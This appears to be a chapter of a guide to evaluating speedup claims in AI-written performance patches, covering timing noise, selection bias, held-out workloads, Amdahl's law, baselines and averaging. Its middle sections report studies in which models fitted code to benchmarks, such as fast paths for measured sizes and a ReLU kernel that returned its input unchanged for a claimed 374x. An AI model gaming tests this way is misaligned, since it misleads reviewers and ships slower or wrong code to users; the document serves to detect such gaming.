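SWE-Perf did worst, although its timings were the steadiest of the three, because its gains were so small. A typical GSO patch cuts the running time by more than half, so a variation of 4 percentage points doesn't change the result. The typical SWE-Perf patch had a gain of practically zero, and 101 of the 138 patches that ran were within 5 points of zero, where a variation of 1.4 points can easily change the result. The SWE-Perf figure is the gain that the rank test could support, which may be smaller than the plain difference between the averages. A figure near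 zero therefore doesn't prove that a patch does nothing, only that 20 runs per side could not show an effect.

Chen and colleagues attribute the small gains to the workloads. SWE-Perf took its workloads from the unit tests already in each repository, and a unit test may spend hardly any time in the code that the patch speeds up. The other two benchmarks use workloads written to measure performance. An agent that times its patch by running the project's test suite has the same problem, and reducing timing noise on the machine would not solve it. The agent needs a workload that spends more of its time in the changed code, provided that users run such workloads too.

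A patch must pass all twelve replays, so one with a 95% chance of passing each, independently, would meet the requirement only 54% of the time. This may account for part of GSO's poor showing, since at least 52 of its patches were faster than base in every replay but failed the rule in at least one. Disagreement between machines is not always an error, because a patch can be faster on one processor and slower on another. In that case, the PR should name the processor.

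### Choosing the fastest of many candidates

Agents often write several versions of an optimization, time each one and submit the fastest. The winning time is then biased low, even if every timing was done honestly, because a version can come out fastest partly through random variation in the timings.

Imagine 100 candidates that are all exactly as fast as base. The agent times each one once, with a random error of 5%. The luckiest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.5 standard deviations from the mean, so the winner appears to take 12.5% less time than base, a speedup of 1.14×. Averaging more runs per candidate shrinks the illusion but doesn't remove it:

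| Equally fast candidates | Apparent saving of the winner, 1 run each | Apparent saving of the winner, 25 runs each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 7.7% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 16.2% | 3.2% |

Real candidates differ in speed, so picking the one that measures fastest usually gains something. If their true times vary around the base version's time with a standard deviation of 2%, and the timing error is again 5%, the best of 100 will look about 13.5% faster than base but really be about 1.9% faster. Choosing that candidate is sensible, but the timing used to choose it is useless as an estimate of its speed because it overstates the improvement about sevenfold.

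Removing the bias from picking the fastest candidate takes little extra benchmarking. Once the agent has chosen, it discards the timings it used to choose and times the base and the winner again. The luck that made the candidate win doesn't carry over to the new runs, so their average doesn't have this bias. Thirty new interleaved runs of each version would show the 1.9% candidate as roughly 2% faster, give or take 2.6%, and a reviewer would see that the gain is in doubt.

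The same inflation occurs with a single patch if the agent repeats the comparison until the result looks good. An agent that runs a 3-run comparison ten times on a patch with no effect and keeps the best result will report a gain of about 6% on the 100-millisecond task. Testing such a patch on 20 independent benchmarks gives a 64% chance that at least one will show a significant difference at the 5% level. The final log looks the same whether it came from the first attempt or the tenth, so a reviewer has to ask how many candidates, runs and benchmarks the agent tried.

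Repeating the timings removes only the luck that changes from run to run. If one of the 100 candidates won because its code happened to be placed at a favorable address, the same executable will be just as fast in the new runs. Rebuilding base and the winner with several link orders would expose this. Testing on a different processor might also expose it, since Mytkowicz and colleagues found that the best link order for perlbench on one of their machines was not the best on the other.

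## Whether the timed inputs represent real use

A careful timing shows how much faster a patch makes the software on the inputs its author chose. Users have other inputs, and the same patch can make the software faster on some of them and slower on others.

For example, Qi and colleagues found that PR 127 to java-util, a library of Java utilities, made a map search 4.8× faster on 600 keys but 9% slower on the four keys in the PR's own test. The patch replaced a linear scan with a binary search. A linear scan compares the wanted key with each stored key in turn, so finding one key among 600 takes about 300 comparisons on average. A binary search works on sorted keys and halves the remaining range at every step, so it needs about 10. With four keys, the scan averages 2.5 comparisons and the binary search takes 2 or 3, with extra arithmetic at each step. Leaving aside a bug that made the new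 code miss some keys, that would explain why the search got faster only on larger maps.

The effect of other patches also depends on input size. Of the 30 merged patches that Qi and colleagues timed at three sizes, 8 were slower than the unpatched code at one of them. Of the 18 that counted as successes, 5 made the software faster only at the larger sizes. Many patch authors never try a larger size. Among the 140 agent patches that came with a performance test or benchmark, 49 used a toy workload, 66 a realistically sized one and 23 a parameterized one.

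### Weighting inputs by the time they take

To turn several speedups into one figure, a reviewer needs to know what share of base's running time each kind of input takes up. If the shares are *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on, and the speedups are *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, then

overall speedup = 1 ÷ (*w*₁/*s*₁ + *w*₂/*s*₂ + …)

Suppose a patch gives a 2× speedup on inputs that take 20% of the original running time and 0.8× on the rest. The new running time is 0.2/2 + 0.8/0.8 = 1.1 times the old one, so the program takes 10% longer. Averaging the two speedups with the same weights gives 1.04×, which looks like a small gain.

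The weights have to be shares of time, not of calls. In the java-util patch, the gain on 600-key maps makes up for the loss on four-key maps once the large maps account for about 10% of the lookup time. If a lookup among 600 keys originally took 100 times as long as one among four, the large maps would reach that share with roughly one lookup in 900. The patch could therefore save time overall even though nearly every call became slower. Settling whether it does would take a log of map sizes from a running application, because the PR's test covers only four-key maps.

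### Specialization, overfitting and recognizing the benchmark

Treating some inputs differently is often good engineering. For example, many sorting functions switch to a simpler method for short lists because it is faster there. This specialization is legitimate because it covers inputs that users really have, and all other inputs still get the right answer at about the old speed.

A patch can overfit a benchmark even without special-case code. An author who tries many variations and keeps the one that scores best may choose a method that relies on a feature the benchmark's inputs happen to share, such as evenly spread values. That method loses its speed advantage on data without the feature.

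A patch can also check for an exact array size or parameter value used in the benchmark and run a highly tuned path only for that value, while other inputs run slowly or produce wrong results. An agent may write such code without intending to deceive, because the benchmark gives it feedback only on those values.

Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PERFOPT-Bench*, compare this behavior with profile-guided optimization, in which a developer studies how a program runs on typical inputs and tunes the code for them. Their test is to replace the benchmark's inputs with equivalent ones. A valid optimization should keep a similar benefit, whereas a shortcut tied to the benchmark loses it. They add that tuning for one fixed workload can be sound if the program will run that workload in deployment, so the same code may be acceptable in one project but not in another.

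In Cui and colleagues' benchmark, agents try to speed up 12 correct but deliberately slow C programs. The researchers ran seven combinations of model and agent software on each program, and an expert inspected the agents' work when a speedup looked suspiciously large. They list seven of the 84 results as shortcuts, including a 110× speedup of a climate model, a result they discarded. In one case, the agent studied how the validation program called the code, found regularities specific to the benchmark and changed the code to fit them.

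On a task that solves large systems of equations, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 independently found the same shortcut, which produced the expected answers without the general calculation. When Cui and colleagues repeated the task with instructions that ruled out such shortcuts, GPT-5.5 reached a valid 13.1× speedup and Kimi K2.6 got no speedup (0.99×). A reviewer therefore can't tell from a shortcut whether a real speedup was available. The rate of seven in 84 is also unreliable, because a single expert reviewed only the suspicious results and each combination ran only once.

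### How often gains fail on new configurations

*Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) measures how often gains disappear when nobody has asked the model to exploit the benchmark. It uses two suites of GPU programming tasks for Apple chips, with 10 tasks from scientific computing and 12 from cryptography. For each task, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5 starts with a working kernel and proposes one revision per round for 10 to 15 rounds.

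The test harness compiles each revision, checks its output and times it, usually on three configurations. A revision replaces the current version only if its combined score is higher, and the model receives the speed on each configuration before its next attempt. After the last round, the harness runs the highest-scoring version on one held-out configuration, which has a different size, parameter or data distribution. The task descriptions included an instruction to write code that works on any configuration.

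In 53 of 65 runs, the winner was at least 1.05× faster than the starting version on the measured configurations. On the held-out configuration, 16 of those 53 winners (30%) either produced a wrong result or were at most 1.02× faster than the starting version.

Gallego describes four ways in which a win can mislead, and separates them from wins that have no room to show on the held-out configuration:

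| What happened | Cases | Example | Measured speedup | Held-out speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned the measured configuration and neglected others | 9 | Opus 4.7, polynomial sums | 8.14× | 0.90× |
| Wrong result on a path that the search never ran | 2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, table lookups | 36.5× | Wrong output |
| Method fitted to the measured data or sizes | 3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, sorting into buckets | 6.87× | 1.02× |
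| Wrote a branch for a held-out configuration named in the task | 4, counted as successes | Gemini 3.1 Pro, hashing | 10.4× | 15.7× |
| Real gain, but the hardware limit hid it | 2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, number transforms | 1.40× | 1.01× |

In the polynomial task, every measured configuration had degree 2. Opus 4.7 added a fast path for degree 2, which it described as "the benchmark case". The held-out configuration had degree 3, so it used the general path, which was slower than the original code.

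The bucket task is an example of overfitting. Its measured data was spread evenly across the buckets, while the held-out data was concentrated in a few. Gemini's method worked well when parallel threads seldom needed the same bucket, but on the held-out data the threads had to wait for one another. Opus 4.7 made a similar choice, and its speedup fell from 8.36× to 1.18×, which still counted as a success.

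The 30% figure includes the two real gains that the hardware limit hid. It excludes four wins whose code has a branch for the held-out configuration, which the task descriptions had named by mistake. If the two gains are removed and the four wins are added, 18 of the 53 wins (34%) show some kind of fitting to the test.

Gallego repeated the three affected tasks with and without naming the test configuration in the task description. The models had written four branches for a named configuration, and all four disappeared when the description no longer named it. In one task, GPT-5.5's held-out speedup dropped from 2.31× with the disclosure to 0.68× without it. The number of successes barely changed: 7 of 9 runs passed with the disclosure and 8 of 9 without it. Naming the test input therefore inflated the result only where that input needed substantially different code.

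The rates are uncertain because the study used one chip and ran each pairing of model and task once. Sixteen failures among 53 wins would be consistent with a true failure rate of about 20% to 44% if the wins were independent, but wins on the same task probably are not. When Gallego reran the polynomial task with Opus 4.7, the held-out result was again 0.89×, but the new code favored a different feature of the measured configurations. A rerun of another task produced no win.

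The classification also involves judgment. A language model assigned the categories, and the study's authors reviewed them. A second model, which had not seen the first one's answers, agreed on the category in 15 of 21 cases and on whether the code was fitted to the test in 18.

An agent that writes a single patch has fewer chances to fit it to a benchmark than one that repeatedly edits and times its code. But many agents do work the second way, and ten rounds were enough here for the code to fit the benchmark.

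### Hard cases

Code that treats each input size as a special case can still be general if it covers every allowed size. In a hashing task with three allowed state sizes, Opus 4.7 wrote and tuned a separate path for each. Its held-out speedup was 1.06×, so Gallego treats the gain as real. On the same task, GPT-5.5 tuned only the measured size, and its result fell from 1.25× on that size to 0.92× on the held-out inputs. Both programs check the size, so a reviewer who searched the code for such checks would have flagged both and would still have had to time the other sizes to tell them apart.

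An exact size check can also be harmless. GPT-5.5 added a fast path to a fluid simulation for the grid sizes in the benchmark, explaining that "the benchmark sizes are already known". The winning patch was 1.33× faster on the measured grids and 1.01× on the held-out one. Gallego counts this as a failure because the task called for general code. But a laboratory that always uses those grid sizes would get the whole gain, and nobody else would lose speed. A PR could accurately report a 1.33× speedup on the measured sizes and no change elsewhere.

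GPT-5.5 did much the same in a simulation of magnetic spins. The held-out grid ran at 0.88× the original speed, so the fast path would slow the simulation for people using other grid sizes. The code had the same form in both cases, and only a timing on another size could tell them apart.

A patch can fit the timed inputs without checking for them. In a task that multiplies numbers for cryptography, Opus 4.7 rewrote a shared subroutine to use small lookup tables. In the measured mode, each thread contained 3 copies of the subroutine, and the program ran 2.10× faster. In the held-out mode, each thread contained 15 copies, which needed more registers (the processor's fastest storage) than the GPU could provide, and the program ran at 0.34× its original speed. Opus 4.7 never mentioned the held-out mode in its reasoning over ten rounds.

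The two graders disagreed over whether this was overfitting or recognition of the configuration. The label matters little to a maintainer, because users of the second mode get much slower code either way.

Some shortcuts depend on the values in the input rather than its size. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a GPU kernel that GPT-5.5 wrote for ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. KernelBench fills its test arrays with random numbers between 0 and 1, so ReLU has no effect on them. The model's code checked whether the array had the shape used in the test and, if so, returned the input unchanged, for a reported speedup of 374×.

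Returning the input unchanged is a valid fast path for an array without negative numbers, but the code never checked for them. Checking would require reading every number in the array. Since ReLU mainly reads each number and writes it back, the check would take up much of the time the fast path was meant to save. A fast path is valid only if its condition guarantees the right answer, and the measured time should include the time spent testing that condition.

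Zhang and colleagues added a hidden test suite that runs each GPU kernel on the original values and on the same values multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. They kept the array shapes fixed because they regard specializing for a shape as a normal GPU optimization. That is reasonable for a model that always processes arrays of one shape.

The hidden tests affected 11.6% of the problems. On problems with a single operation, they lowered GPT-5.5's average speedup from 1.37× to 1.17×, and a fairer baseline then reduced it further. Some failures on these tests may be ordinary numerical bugs, since the tests also check for overflow with large values and loss of precision near zero.

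These tests check the output on the new values but not the speed, which Zhang and colleagues measured only on the original distribution. They would miss code that is correct everywhere but fast only on the benchmark's values. In Gallego's study, all nine winners that did not account for other configurations still gave correct results on the held-out one, so a correctness test would have passed them, even though eight ran slower than the original code.

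### Choosing inputs the author has not seen

A held-out workload is a set of inputs that the author did not see while writing the patch. Gallego recommends timing both the original and the patched code on it, and choosing inputs that the author could not have guessed. Inputs to cryptographic code can be easy to guess, for example, because the standards use only a handful of fixed parameters and a model may know them all. In the repeated experiment, GPT-5.5 wrote a code path for a standard 32-byte value even though the description no longer mentioned it. It had also tuned the other lengths, and the speedup carried over.

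Input size is harder for an agent to guess, as long as the reviewer avoids obvious choices such as powers of two. The two grid simulations exposed GPT-5.5's fast paths because the held-out grids were 192 and 1,536 cells wide, which are not powers of two. If an agent reports timings for 1,024 and 4,096 records, a reviewer might try 3,000.

If code contains special paths for ten exact sizes, a reviewer who picks one of 100,000 possible sizes at random has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting one of those paths. That limit doesn't apply to a condition such as "more than 1,000 records", which covers many sizes. Changing the size may also fail to expose a method fitted to evenly spread data, so the reviewer should change the distribution too. Data in which a few values are very common, or a list that is already nearly sorted, would be a useful second test.

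Keeping a few inputs secret is more practical than adding more visible ones. Gallego gives a worst-case limit on how far a version's score on the visible inputs can exceed its true average, with 95% confidence:

largest excess = √(((*k* + 1) × ln 2 + ln 20) ÷ (2*N*))

Here the excess is a fraction of the score's full range, and *N* is the number of test configurations, drawn at random from the ones that matter. *k* is the number of yes-or-no answers the author has received about which version scored higher. After ten answers on three configurations, the limit is 1.33, which exceeds the full range and so guarantees nothing. Lowering it to 0.1 with the same ten answers would take about 530 configurations. Real overfitting is usually milder than the worst case, but three visible inputs offer little protection against an agent that keeps revising its code.

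Instructions not to specialize code for particular parameter values may not prevent it. The polynomial task forbade building these values into the compiled code. Opus 4.7's winning solution complied by reading the value at run time, but then branched on it.

Held-out inputs also need to resemble what users have, and the 500 unrelated files in the iPhotron test may not. If a project records real requests, its maintainers can give the patch's author one sample of them and time the patch on another. The second sample reflects real use, and the author can't have tuned the code to its exact contents.

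### From one function to the whole program

Even with representative inputs, a function's speedup is not the program's speedup. The part of the program that the patch doesn't touch has a speedup of 1, and putting that into the weighted formula gives Amdahl's law. If the function takes a fraction *p* of the running time and becomes *s* times faster, then

program speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

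Doubling the speed of a function that takes 10% of a program's running time makes the whole program about 1.05× faster (1 ÷ (0.9 + 0.05)). Even if the function took no time, the program would be only about 1.11× faster. By the same formula, a patch can't make a program 1.5× faster unless the code it improves took at least a third of the original running time.

The fraction has to come from a profile of the original program on a realistic workload. A profile of the function's own benchmark would put *p* near 100%, because the benchmark does almost nothing else. The fraction also changes after each patch. Once the function in the example is twice as fast, it takes about 5% of the running time, so doubling its speed again would speed up the program by less than 3%.

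When the reviewer of the Skyrim Community Shaders PR asked whether the code was a hot path, they were asking for *p*. Suppose the game draws 60 frames a second, so each frame takes 16.7 milliseconds. If each frame makes 100 of the lookups that Copilot cached, at 50 nanoseconds each, the lookups take 5 microseconds, or 0.03% of the frame. Removing them entirely would make the game about 0.03% faster, which no player would notice. If a profile showed that they took 10% of each frame, the same patch could be well worth merging.

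### Timing the whole program

An end-to-end benchmark runs the function inside the program, so there is no need to estimate *p*. Huang and colleagues' RealisticTritonBench works this way. Its 31 tasks come from merged pull requests to PyTorch, vLLM and SGLang, widely used frameworks for running AI models. For each task, an agent writes a GPU kernel, and the harness puts it into the framework in place of the developers' version.

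The harness runs the framework's unit tests and checks whether a language model that uses the new GPU kernel is still as accurate as before. A separate client program then sends requests and records how long a user would wait for the first token (a word or part of a word) and for each later token. The client measures from request to response, so its timings include everything the framework does in between.

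An attempt succeeds if it passes as many unit tests as the developers' merged patch, preserves the model's accuracy, and reaches at least 98% of the merged patch's speed on both measures. On average, the five model configurations that Huang and colleagues tested passed all the unit tests in 43% of tasks but succeeded in only 19%.

Among the attempts that passed all the unit tests, the average speedup was 1.06× for the first token and 0.96× for later ones. These ratios compare the agent's code with the developers' merged patch, not with the code the patch replaced. A value near 1× means the agent's code was about as fast as the merged patch, and it may still have been faster than the older code. The 1.06× depends heavily on GPT-5.4, which averaged 1.375× on a small number of working GPU kernels. The other four configurations averaged between 0.94× and 1.01×.

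One of the slower attempts lacked a legitimate specialization. Its task involved a GPU kernel that adjusts the probabilities of a language model's next token and can apply a penalty for repetition. The developers' version skipped the penalty calculation when a request didn't use it, while the agent's version always ran it. A microbenchmark in which every request used the penalty would not have shown the difference.

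End-to-end timing is less sensitive than a microbenchmark because the rest of the program dilutes the gain and adds its own variation. If a GPU kernel takes 5% of the serving time and a patch makes it 1.2× faster, the whole system becomes only 1.008× faster. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the measured speedups varied by about 1% between runs, so a single comparison could easily fail to show the gain. If individual timings have a standard deviation of 1%, detecting the gain with 80% probability takes about 23 runs of each version. In a microbenchmark with the same relative variation, the kernel's time would fall by 17%, and a few runs would be enough.

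Slowdowns are just as easy to miss. The benchmark's threshold of 0.98 allows the total time to rise by about 2%, so a GPU kernel that accounts for 5% of that time could become 40% slower and still pass. Huang and colleagues need some tolerance because timings vary between runs, but a framework that accepted many such patches would gradually slow down.

A PR for a small improvement therefore needs a microbenchmark on representative inputs to measure the function's speedup, and a profile to show the function's share of the program's runtime. Amdahl's law then predicts the whole program's speedup. If the prediction is 1.008× and an end-to-end run shows 1.00×, the two are consistent. If repeated end-to-end runs show 0.95×, the patch is slowing down something that the microbenchmark left out, for example by evicting other functions' data from the cache.

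## Whether the baseline is a fair comparison

To decide whether to merge a patch, a reviewer needs to compare it with what would run without it. That is normally the current code, built and configured as it is in production. If a web service runs a release build with eight worker threads, the baseline is that setup, even if its developers test a debug build with one thread.

A claim that code is better than the alternatives, such as "the fastest parser for this format", needs the best available alternative, with sensible settings, as its baseline. Suppose a project reads a file in 300 milliseconds with version 2 of a parsing library, and a patch replaces the library with 400 lines of new code that take 100 milliseconds. The project's users would get a 3× speedup. But if version 3 of the library takes 110 milliseconds, the new code is only 1.1× as fast as the best alternative. Maintainers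 who see only the first figure might take on 400 lines of code when an upgrade would bring nearly the same gain.

A baseline can also be too strong for the decision at hand. For example, the developers' merged patches in Huang and colleagues' tests would be too strong a baseline for a project still running the older code.

### Common ways to get a slow baseline

| Weak baseline | Why it is slow | Fairer choice |
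|---|---|---|
| Debug build | The compiler's optimizations are off and extra checks are on | The build that users get |
| Default precision | The hardware has a faster number format that the default leaves off | The precision used in production |
| Uncompiled framework code | Each operation runs separately | Compiled code, if production compiles it |
| Untuned library call | The call uses one thread, or a data layout that the library has to convert | The call as an experienced user would write it |
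| Outdated release | A later version already contains a similar gain | The version the project would ship |
| Wrong commit | The code includes the patch, or lacks other recent changes | The target branch with and without the patch |

A comparison is still unfair if base and head share the same wrong settings. For example, a patch that copies the body of a small function into the loop that calls it might cut the running time by 30% in a debug build, where every function call takes time. In a release build, the compiler often makes the same change itself, and the two versions then take equally long.

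### Which commit the baseline comes from

The pull request for the Blender extension had no real baseline, because both of its profiles came from the patch's own branch. This was in effect an A/A control, so the patch could not have caused any improvement between the two profiles. A single run of the original code would have shown the slowdown that Qi and colleagues later measured. A related patch to the same extension, which added another cache, crashed before its benchmark finished.

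This mistake is easy to make. An agent may forget to switch branches before the first run, or the build may reuse files compiled from the patched code. To avoid both problems, Qi and colleagues checked out the two commits separately, built each one and ran the same workload on both. GitHub keeps a pull request's last commit even after its author deletes the branch, so a reviewer can do the same for old pull requests.

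Comparing two different commits can still be misleading. CodSpeed, a benchmarking service, suggests three bases for comparison: the pull request's base, the default branch and the parent commit. Suppose the code took 100 milliseconds when the author started the branch, and the patch cuts that to 80. Meanwhile, somebody else's change has cut the time on the default branch to 70. The patched code is 1.25 times as fast as its starting point but only 0.88 times as fast as the current default branch. Neither ratio predicts the effect of merging, because the patched code lacks the other change. The author should bring the branch up to date and then time the default branch with and without the patch. If both changes removed the same redundant work, the time may stay at 70 milliseconds.

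The parent commit is a poor baseline when a pull request contains several commits, because the parent of the last commit is an earlier draft of the patch. If the first commit slows the program from 100 milliseconds to 200 and the second brings it back to 100, a comparison with the parent shows a 2× speedup, although the program is no faster than it was before the pull request.

### A stronger baseline for AI-written GPU kernels

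KernelBench compares each AI-written GPU kernel with PyTorch, which by default multiplies matrices of 32-bit numbers at full precision. Recent NVIDIA GPUs can multiply them much faster in a lower-precision mode called TF32. Zhang and colleagues measured how much this setting can affect the comparison.

A GPU kernel that uses TF32, a reduced-precision mode, will look much faster than PyTorch at full precision, even if it only matches what PyTorch can do with TF32 turned on. A 32-bit floating-point number (FP32) stores its significant digits in 23 bits, or about seven decimal digits. In TF32 mode, the GPU rounds each input to 10 of those bits, or about three decimal digits, while keeping the same range of magnitudes. It can then multiply the numbers on its Tensor Cores, circuits designed to multiply small blocks of matrices, and a large multiplication can run up to eight times as fast. PyTorch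 users can turn the mode on with one line of code.

Zhang and colleagues built the benchmark KernelBench-Verified, which turns TF32 on for PyTorch, adds the hidden tests on altered input values, and records memory use. In May 2026, seven models each wrote five GPU kernels for every KernelBench problem and could not revise them after a test. The researchers kept the fastest correct kernel from each set of five and timed it on an H200 GPU. The 250 problems include 100 single operations, 100 chains of operations and 50 complete neural networks, but the researchers excluded three of the chains.

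The best model, GPT-5.5, had an average speedup of 1.43× under the original rules and 0.88× under the new ones. The other six models averaged between 0.47× and 0.80× under the new rules.

The baseline and the hidden tests both contributed to the fall in average speedup. On chains of operations, many of which include a large matrix multiplication, turning on TF32 in the baseline lowered GPT-5.5's average from 1.67× to 0.88×, and the hidden tests then lowered it to 0.85×. On single operations, the hidden tests had already lowered the average to 1.17×, and TF32 then lowered it to 0.90×. On 59 of the 250 problems, TF32 cut at least one model's speedup by half or more. TF32 makes little difference to operations that involve no matrix multiplication or convolution.

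GPT-5.5 beat the stronger baseline on 53% of the problems, so most of its kernels were not slower than PyTorch. Its average was 0.88× because its losses were larger than its gains. The modest slowdown that Zhang and colleagues describe as the typical outcome therefore fits the average but not most of the problems. A project that timed each kernel and merged only the faster ones would still benefit.

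The new baseline is still lenient in that it runs PyTorch in eager mode, which launches each operation separately and writes the result to memory for the next operation to read. PyTorch's compiler, `torch.compile`, can merge operations and avoid many of those transfers. Zhang and colleagues kept eager mode because KernelBench uses it and because the compiler fails on some models, but they expect compiled code to widen the gap on problems with several operations.

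Their best example of a real gain is a GPU kernel that GPT-5.5 wrote for GELU, an operation common in neural networks. It was 8.52× faster than eager PyTorch and used about half the memory. The PyTorch code launched seven kernels, each of which read from and wrote to memory, while GPT-5.5's version did everything in one pass. The 8.52× figure is right for a project that runs this code in eager mode, but it is probably far too high for one that compiles its models, because the compiler can also merge such steps.

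### Whether TF32 is fair when the task asks for full precision

KernelBench's problems specify 32-bit numbers, so it's reasonable to object that a TF32 baseline is less precise than the task requires. Zhang and colleagues reply that the loss of accuracy is negligible when running neural networks and that practitioners routinely use TF32. But a program that simulates a bridge may need all seven digits of precision. If so, its maintainers would leave TF32 off, so they should use full precision as the baseline and reject a patch that gets its speed from TF32.

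For a fair comparison, both versions must have the same permission to round. Suppose a program spends 8 milliseconds on a matrix multiplication at full precision, or 2 in TF32, followed by 1 millisecond of smaller operations. A patch cuts the smaller operations to 0.5 milliseconds. Depending on the settings, the same patch appears to be anything from a large speedup to a serious slowdown:

| Base | Head | Times | Speedup |
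|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | Full precision | 9 ms → 8.5 ms | 1.06× |
| TF32 | TF32 | 3 ms → 2.5 ms | 1.2× |
| Full precision | TF32 | 9 ms → 2.5 ms | 3.6× |
| TF32 | Full precision | 3 ms → 8.5 ms | 0.35× |

A mismatch like the one in the last row may explain some of the low scores in KernelBench-Verified. One problem multiplies two matrices and then applies four smaller operations. GPT-5.5 merged those four into one, and its version scored 0.21×. Zhang and colleagues explain that merging them saves little because the multiplication takes up most of the time, by their estimate about 0.8 of PyTorch's 0.95 milliseconds. That would explain a speedup close to 1×, but 0.21× means that GPT-5.5's version took about 4.5 milliseconds. Its multiplication may still have run at full precision while PyTorch used TF32. If this happened often, part of the fall to 0.88× reflects more precise arithmetic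 rather than worse code. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their baseline penalizes kernels that leave the multiplication to NVIDIA's library.

A second experiment used BF16, a 16-bit number format for which PyTorch uses Tensor Cores by default. GPT-5.5's average speedup was 1.63× on chains of operations, 1.12× on complete networks and 0.90× on single operations. Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the faster multiplication, which leaves the smaller operations with a larger share of the running time. But the models wrote new code for this experiment, and GPT-5.5 solved 84.5% of the chains correctly instead of 99%, so the two experiments' averages cover different sets of problems.

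A practical rule is to let the baseline use any setting whose output would pass the check applied to the patch. If a reviewer will accept an error of 0.1% from the patched code, the original code should be allowed the same error.

### Speed gained by using more memory

A patch may run faster because it uses more memory than the baseline. Among GPT-5.5's correct GPU kernels, 28% raised peak memory use (the most memory reserved at any moment during a run). The kernels used less memory than PyTorch on 82% of the single operations but on 36% of the complete networks.

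Using more memory can cancel a speedup when the GPU is nearly full. Suppose base processes a batch of 32 requests in 100 milliseconds, or 320 requests a second. Head processes a batch in 80 milliseconds but needs twice the memory per request, so only 16 fit. Head therefore handles only 200 requests a second, over a third fewer than base. In that case, the author should compare the versions with the same amount of memory available, letting each use the largest batch that fits.

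Using more memory doesn't guarantee a speedup. Gemini 3 Flash rearranged a network's weights in advance so the GPU wouldn't have to rearrange them on every run. NVIDIA's library already does this with almost no overhead. The new version used 1.81 times as much memory and ran at 0.26 times the speed of PyTorch.

### How averages of speedups mislead

A patch often affects several tasks, and the choice of average can make a slowdown look like a speedup. Suppose two tasks each take 1 second. The patch makes one 10 times as fast, so it takes 0.1 seconds, and the other half as fast, so it takes 2. The arithmetic mean of the two speed ratios is 5.25, but the total time rises from 2 seconds to 2.1, or by 5%.

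| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of the speedups | (10 + 0.5) ÷ 2 | 5.25× |
| Geometric mean of the speedups | √(10 × 0.5) | 2.24× |
| Ratio of total times | 2 ÷ 2.1 | 0.95× |

The arithmetic mean also depends on which version is the baseline. Speedups of 10× and 0.5× have a mean of 5.25×. If the two versions swap places, the speedups become 0.1× and 2×, with a mean of 1.05×, so each version appears faster than the other. The geometric mean doesn't have this flaw, because swapping the versions turns 2.24× into its reciprocal, 0.45×. Zhang and colleagues use the geometric mean for their averages.

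But the geometric mean ignores how long each task takes. If the task that became 10× faster originally took an hour and the other took a second, the total time falls almost tenfold. If the first took a second and the other an hour, the total almost doubles. The geometric mean is 2.24× in both cases. It is useful for comparing models on a set of unrelated problems whose lengths are arbitrary. For deciding whether to merge a patch, the total time is better, with each task counted as often as users run it.

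A few extreme results can distort even a geometric mean. The three chains that Zhang and colleagues excluded produce zero for any input. One, for instance, takes the average of a single number and subtracts it from that number. GPT-5.5 returned zeros without doing the calculation, for speedups of 71×, 34× and 235×. The answers were correct, but including them would have raised GPT-5.5's geometric mean on chains from 0.85× to about 0.98×. In an arithmetic mean, those three results alone would have contributed about 3.4×.

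An average can also rise because slow results drop out. When Zhang and colleagues tightened the permitted numerical error from 0.001 to 0.0001, the share of single operations that GPT-5.5 solved correctly fell from 99% to 83%. Its average speedup rose from 0.90× to 1.25×, even though none of its code had become faster, because the stricter check removed mostly slow kernels. A project that keeps its old code whenever a patch fails could count each failure as 1×, which keeps failures in the average without treating them as slowdowns.

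### The hardware limit as a reference

A hardware limit gives a reviewer a reference that doesn't depend on how well somebody wrote the competing code. A program has to move its data and carry out its arithmetic, and the processor can do each only so fast:

minimum time = the larger of (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth) and (operations ÷ peak operations per second)

The formula takes the larger value instead of the sum because a processor can fetch some data while it calculates with other data.

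Scaling Intelligence Lab gives 0.138 milliseconds as the minimum time for multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on an H100. The arithmetic sets this limit. Each of the 4,096² results requires 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions, for a total of 137 billion operations, and the GPU can do at most about 990 trillion a second. Reading both matrices and writing the result moves about 100 million bytes, which at 3.35 terabytes a second takes much less time than the arithmetic. If the baseline already takes 0.2 milliseconds, no patch that does the same work can be more than 1.45× faster.

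ReLU does almost no arithmetic, so memory bandwidth limits its speed. KernelBench applies it to an array of 4,096 × 393,216 four-byte numbers. The GPU has to read 6.4 gigabytes and write another 6.4, which takes at least 2.7 milliseconds at the H200's 4.8 terabytes a second. GPT-5.5's version appeared to be 374 times faster than PyTorch's. For that speedup to be real, the PyTorch version would have had to take at least a second, but PyTorch needs only a few milliseconds for such an operation. A reviewer could therefore have rejected the figure without reading the code or running another test.

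The same check works for ordinary CPU software. If a program searches 8 gigabytes of records in memory and the machine can read 40 gigabytes a second, a full scan takes at least 0.2 seconds. A time of 5 milliseconds means the program didn't read most of the records.

If the counts of bytes and operations are right and the data starts in main memory, no program can do all the work in less than the minimum time. A shorter time means the measurement is wrong or the program skipped some of the work. Skipping work can be legitimate, for example if the search uses an index, but the reviewer should then ask how long the index takes to build and update. The minimum time must also be calculated for the number format the program uses, because a GPU kernel that switches to a faster format can finish in less than the minimum time for full precision.

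### Scoring a GPU kernel against the limit

The score in SOL-ExecBench, from Lin and colleagues, combines a hardware limit with a baseline. A tool called SOLAR traces each problem's PyTorch code and counts the operations. It also counts the bytes that an ideal program would have to move if it merged steps and didn't write intermediate results to main memory. These counts give the minimum time, and the score is

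score = (baseline − limit) ÷ ((candidate − limit) + (baseline − limit))

where all three quantities are times. A candidate as fast as the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. If the baseline takes 100 µs and a candidate takes 50, the speedup is 2×. The candidate scores 1 if the limit is 50 µs, because no further improvement is possible, but only 0.68 if the limit is 5 µs.

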